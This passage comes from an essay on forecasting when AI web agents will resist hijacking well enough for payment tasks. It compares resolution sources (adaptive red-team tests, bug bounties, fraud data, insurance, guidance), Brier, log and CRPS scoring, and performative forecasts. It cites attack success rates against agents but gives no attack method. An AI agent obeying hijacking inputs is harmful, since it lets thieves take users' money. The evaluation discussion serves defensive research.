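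This question is about when someone *shows* that an agent meets the limit, which may be well after an agent first meets it. If probability accumulates evenly between the dates in the illustrative forecast, the chance that an agent meets the tier 2 limits by the end of 2029 is about 29%. With an 18-month delay for testing, the chance that someone has shown it by then is about 14%.

The question also addresses only the limit for targeted users. Tier 2's other two conditions, on average losses and on cover for a single attack on many users, each need their own question.

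The answer may also be "no" just because nobody ran the test. Cancelling the question in that case would bias the results, because developers are more likely to pay for a test they expect to pass. It is better to ask separately whether anyone will publish a qualifying test, or to set aside money to run one.

### Five ways to resolve the question

A test is only one possible source. The table compares it with four others.

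| Source | What it measures | Wrongly "secure" if | Wrongly "not yet" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive tests | q × a | The developer trained on the scenarios, or the attacker was weak | The attacker had advantages that criminals lack, or the testers retired the benchmark |
| Bug-bounty payouts | How hard it is to find one attack | The reward is too small to attract skilled attackers | The judges treat one payout as proof of general weakness |
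| Reported fraud rates | Average losses | Victims and companies don't disclose thefts | The figures include ordinary scams |
| Insurers' terms | Expected loss, plus the insurer's margin and caution | Policies cap losses or exclude attacks on many customers | Insurers exclude AI because they lack data |
| Official guidance | An agency's judgement | The agency yields to commercial or political pressure | Nobody withdraws an old warning |

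Adaptive tests are the only source that directly measures the limit for targeted users. Their main weakness is that benchmarks change or disappear. A question tied to the ART benchmark, which Anthropic has dropped, would have lost its source just as the answer was becoming "yes". A question should therefore name a successor benchmark in advance, though the successor may be harder, as Gray Swan's revised benchmark was for Opus 5.

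Testers can keep most scenarios secret to guard against developers training to the test. If an agent does much better on the published scenarios than on the secret ones, that suggests its developer trained on the published ones. The question can guard against a weak attacker by requiring the attacker to beat an old agent too. Kimi K2 would suit this because anyone can download it and its developer can't withdraw it. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks meant to change something in the environment succeeded against Kimi K2 91% of the time, so an attacker who does much worse has not tried hard enough. This check sets only a minimum, because attacks that beat weak models often fail on strong ones.

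Bug bounties have the advantage of letting outsiders choose how to attack. But an unclaimed reward may just mean that nobody tried, since a researcher who sees a 1% chance of winning $10,000 for a week's work can expect to earn only $100. A company can also reject a report, as OpenAI did when the Washington researchers reported an attack without a full demonstration. A bounty resolves a question well only if the organiser logs every attempt, including failures, which effectively makes it an adaptive test.

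Fraud rates come closest to what users care about, but undisclosed breaches are their greatest weakness. If victims report one theft in ten, a true loss of 5 basis points looks like 0.5 basis points, which is within the tier 2 limit on average losses. An auditor could check a random sample of agent payments instead of waiting for complaints. To show that thieves take fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments, the auditor would have to find no thefts in a sample of about 36,900. Judges should also wait, perhaps for a year after the closing date, before settling the question, because companies may discover or admit a breach late. Even then, a low fraud rate doesn't show that an agent resists targeted attacks.

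An insurance premium implies an expected loss. If insurers pay out half of their premiums in claims, a price of 2 basis points implies an expected loss of about 1 basis point. But insurers also change their terms for reasons unrelated to agents' security. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence on AI risk, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Many companies have lost cover without ever buying an AI policy. If a forecasting question resolved on the spread of exclusions, the result would suggest growing danger even if hijackings were becoming rarer.

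Official guidance is the slowest source. CISA and the FBI were still warning about SQL injection in 2024, 26 years after it was publicly described and long after people began using websites and their databases for high-stakes work. An agency has little to gain from declaring a danger over. New guidance that permits a specific use would be more informative than the withdrawal of an old warning, if the agency states the evidence it relied on.

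For tier 2, the best sources are an adaptive test for the targeted limit and audited fraud data for the average limit. The other three are more useful in separate questions.

### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In the versions here, a lower number is better. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score.

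A plausible scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while reporting 0% gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

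Squaring the distance solves the problem. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the result, the Brier score, as

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The forecaster now expects 0.21 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%.

The logarithmic score, or log score, considers only the probability given to what actually happened:

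log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The two rules differ most near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.998 and 0.980) but clearly different log scores (6.9 and 4.6). A forecast of 0% gets an infinite log score, which is a good reason never to forecast 0%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution over dates:

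CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by date s, and t is the date it happens. The term 1{t ≤ s} is 0 before t and 1 from t on. The expression inside the integral is therefore a Brier score for each date, and *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) likewise describes the CRPS as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the number of years between that date and t.

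### Scoring a date that may never come

The CRPS doesn't work if the event may never happen. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a probability of 30%. If the event happens, F stays at or below 70%, so every later year adds at least 0.09 to the score and the total is infinite. If the event never happens, the total is infinite too.

One remedy is to set a fixed date and ask only whether the event happens by then. The illustrative forecast of 48% by December 2031 would get a Brier score of 0.27 if an agent meets the tier 2 limits by then and 0.23 if none does. This method is simple but ignores timing, so a forecaster who expected 2027 and one who expected 2031 could get the same score.

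Yearly checkpoints keep some of that information. The forecaster gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year, and the judge adds up the Brier scores. This sum is a rough version of the CRPS, cut off at the last checkpoint.

The log score can also handle a case in which nothing has happened. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, write the score at a fixed horizon c as

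score = −ln f(t) if the event happens at a date t up to c

score = −ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened by c

Here f(t) is the probability density the forecast gave to that date or, with yearly checkpoints, the probability it gave to that year. The second line uses the survival probability, which is the probability the forecast gave to the event not having happened yet. If no agent has met the tier 2 limits by December 2031, the illustrative forecast scores −ln(0.52), or 0.65.

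The rule cuts off the forecast at the same point as the observation. A judge in 2031 can't distinguish "2040" from "never", so the rule scores only their combined probability. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proved that a log score extended in this way is strictly proper. But Jonkers and colleagues cite a version of the CRPS for censored data that later research showed was not always proper.

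Whether a scoring rule is proper also depends on why observation ended. When observation can end at varying times, Jonkers and colleagues assume that those times are unrelated to when the event would happen, once the known facts about each case are taken into account. A horizon fixed in advance meets this condition. If testers instead drop a benchmark because agents have almost beaten it, they violate the condition by cutting off the forecasts that were about to prove right.

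A judge can also score forecasts of how agents will become secure. The illustrative forecast divides its probability among three routes: a more robust model, surrounding controls and managed losses. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) extends the log score to events that can happen in several ways. The extended score is strictly proper if the censoring is uninformative. A forecaster who expected the right year but the wrong route would then score worse than one who got both right.

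### Two forecasters over five years

Suppose forecasters A and B give these cumulative probabilities that an agent will have passed the tier 2 test by the end of each year.

| Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If an agent first passes in year 4, the outcomes at the checkpoints are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared errors are

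A: 0.30² + 0.60² + 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 1.10

B: 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.70² + 0.60² = 0.90

B scores slightly better, although B thought that probably no agent would pass within five years. A correctly expected an agent to pass, but was far too confident in years 2 and 3. If no agent ever passes, the sums are 2.80 for A and 0.30 for B.

The table gives the result for every outcome. The log score uses the probability each forecaster gave to the year in question. For example, A's probability for year 2 is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

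| First agent passes in | A, squared errors | B, squared errors | A, log score | B, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.70 | 3.20 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Year 2 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Year 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Year 4 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Year 5 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Not within five years | 2.80 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.51 |

The two rules produce different results for year 4. Both forecasters gave that year a probability of 10%, so their log scores are equal. The squared errors also depend on how each forecaster spread the rest of the probability, and they penalise A for putting most of it on earlier years. The squared errors are the better choice for a judge who cares about near misses.

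### Why five checkpoints are not five pieces of evidence

If no agent passes in five years, B beats A at all five checkpoints, and all five wins come from that one fact. The answers are linked because once an agent has passed, the answer at every later checkpoint is "yes". Five checkpoints can therefore produce only six different sequences of answers, compared with 32 for five unrelated yes-or-no questions.

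Treating the checkpoints as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence. The chance of five "no" answers would then be 0.028% under A's forecasts (0.70 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05) and 28.7% under B's, which would favour B by about 1,000 to 1. A actually gave this outcome a 5% chance and B gave it 60%, so the evidence favours B by only 12 to 1.

The worse forecaster can also get the better score on a single question. If B's probabilities are exactly right, there is still a 20% chance that an agent passes in the first three years and A scores better. With eleven independent questions of this kind, A would score better on most of them only about 1% of the time. Adding checkpoints to the same question would not reduce A's chances in this way.

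### When a false "secure" costs more

The squared errors give equal weight to a false "secure" and a false "not yet", but the two mistakes have different consequences. A false "secure" can lead an owner to let an agent handle payments that a thief then steals, perhaps from many users at once. A false "not yet" usually means that people spend some hours on work the agent could have done, and the owner can reverse the decision the following year.

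Suppose that wrongly judging an agent secure costs one owner $9,000, and wrongly judging it not yet secure costs $1,000. If p is the probability that the agent is secure, handing over the task has an expected cost of $9,000 × (1 − p), and waiting has an expected cost of $1,000 × p. Handing over the task is cheaper only if p is above 90%. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives the general rule that the threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

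One could score forecasts by what they would have cost this owner. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls. Forecasts of 10% and 85%, which fall on the same side, would get the same score.

Averaging over owners with different thresholds gives a finer score. Nearly every proper score for a yes-or-no question is an average of this kind, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, and the log score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends asymmetric weights when one kind of error is worse than the other, and the score remains proper with these weights.

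For example, a judge could keep the Brier score's weights for thresholds above 80% and ignore the rest. The score for one checkpoint is then:

| Forecast | Agent not secure | Agent secure |
|---|---|---|
| p up to 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| p above 0.8 | p² − 0.64 | (1 − p)² |

The worst false "secure", a forecast of 100%, now gets a penalty of 0.36, nine times the 0.04 for the worst false "not yet". If no agent ever passes, A's total penalty over the five checkpoints is 0.43 and B's is 0.

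If an agent passes in year 4, A scores 0.01 and B 0.08, so A now wins instead of B, because A's forecast rose above 80% only in year 4. Owners who wait for more than 80% would have handed over their payments at the right time if they had followed A, but would have waited needlessly if they had followed B. Ignoring all lower thresholds also makes the score no longer strictly proper, but a judge can fix this by giving those thresholds a small weight.

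The thresholds in a threshold-weighted CRPS are dates, and some dates get more weight than others. A company that must sign a contract in 2028 could make errors about 2028 count for more. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) notes that this score is still proper. However, at any one date it treats a false "secure" and a false "not yet" alike, so it doesn't replace the asymmetric weights.

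Multiplying the penalty when agents turn out to be insecure gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the judge multiplies the Brier score by nine in that case, and a forecaster believes the chance of security is 50%. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 10%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that any weight that varies with the outcome makes a proper score improper. The public does something similar when it judges forecasters only on the disasters that happened, which favours people who always predict disasters.

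### Forecasts that change the outcome

A widely trusted forecast can affect whether it comes true. If it gives a high probability that agents will be secure, companies may let them handle more money, which attracts better attackers. A low probability may lead developers to spend more on defence.

In some cases no published forecast can be correct. Suppose companies deploy agents only if the published probability that they are secure is above 50%. If companies deploy the agents, criminals find a way to hijack them, so the true probability is 0%. If companies wait, the agents pass the test, so it is 100%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads to measures that prevent the rise.

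Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, for example if optimism attracts investment in security. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 + 0.6r when the published forecast is r. A forecast of 50% is then correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 0% is wrong, since it makes the true probability 20%. But it has a better (lower) expected score of 0.20, because it makes the outcome more predictable. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation.

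In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. Prediction errors in a simple simulation were often larger than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers could design scoring rules that bring the report with the best expected score arbitrarily close to a correct one, if the forecast has limited influence. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a forecast over several years has more than two. Most forecasters have too little influence for this to matter, but a regulator or a large insurer may have enough.

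Conditional questions partly address the problem that a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. For example, forecasters could give the chance that an agent passes the test if companies let agents make more than a billion dollars of unsupervised payments in 2028, and the chance if they don't. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast exists if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the condition, and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome.

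The second requirement is unlikely to hold here, because better security leads to more deployment. If an optimistic forecast persuades companies with weak agents to deploy them too, wide deployment becomes weaker evidence that agents are secure, so the forecast also changes the conditional probability. And because secure agents are more likely to be deployed, a high chance of security given wide deployment doesn't show that deployment is safe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about elections, which a party may win because the economy is already bad.

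Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score because the judge can check only those whose condition is met. A forecaster who can influence which condition is met might make one scenario look attractive because it is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally can't prevent this, though other scores can in some settings.

### Milestones as an early check

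Waiting until 2031 to compare A and B would be slow, and the main question provides little evidence in its first year. If no agent has passed by the end of that year, the result favours B by only 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. A milestone they disagree about more would provide stronger evidence. If A gives a milestone an 80% chance of being reached within the year and B gives it 30%, reaching it favours A by about 2.7 to 1.

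Each route to acceptable risk suggests a milestone for the end of 2027:

- For a robust model, whether adapted, state-changing attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeed less than 1% of the time against some agent, down from 7.9%.
- For surrounding controls, whether a version of CaMeL for screen-based agents completes at least 60% of its 109 test tasks on a single attempt, up from 28%.
- For managed losses, whether an insurer offers cover for hijacked payments that includes a single attack on many customers.

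Skill at forecasting milestones should carry over to forecasting the final outcome when both depend on the same causes. Someone who correctly predicts agents' scores against a fixed set of attacks may understand how developers train models, but not how attackers will respond.

Forecasters who assume that little will change also tend to score well on short-term questions. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record on earlier questions). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A good milestone score is therefore better evidence of skill if it beats both rules and some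 of the milestones involve a change in the trend.

The tournament also found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so listening only to the most accurate participants would barely have changed the long-run estimate. Short-run skill may still be useful over longer periods, but nobody can yet score the long-run forecasts to find out. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already identified slow feedback and the lack of good proxies as the main obstacles to forecasting such risks.

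### How good forecasters are in 2026

On short questions, good forecasters are reliable and AI systems have nearly caught up with them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased.

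Metaculus compares people with AI systems, or bots, in its FutureEval series. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of bots still matters, since a team of all 274 was 12.08 points behind the professionals. Four of the professionals also beat every individual bot.

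Results on another benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to superforecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but its objection is reasonable. The institute plans a new round with human forecasters.

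These results give little evidence of how well bots can forecast a date in the 2030s. The FutureEval questions ran from May to August 2026, and nobody has scored bots of this quality on five-year forecasts. AI systems also seem weaker at conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that they did significantly worse on those than on ordinary ones.

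Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes the same error in more recent forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and by September 2026 it had scored 94%. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September.

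This alone does not justify earlier dates for secure agents, because faster progress helps attackers as well as developers, and meeting the limits also depends on insurers, banks and testers. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about technologies that needed investment and construction. For example, superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Web agents depend on both kinds of progress, so past errors justify a wider spread of dates more than an earlier or later median.
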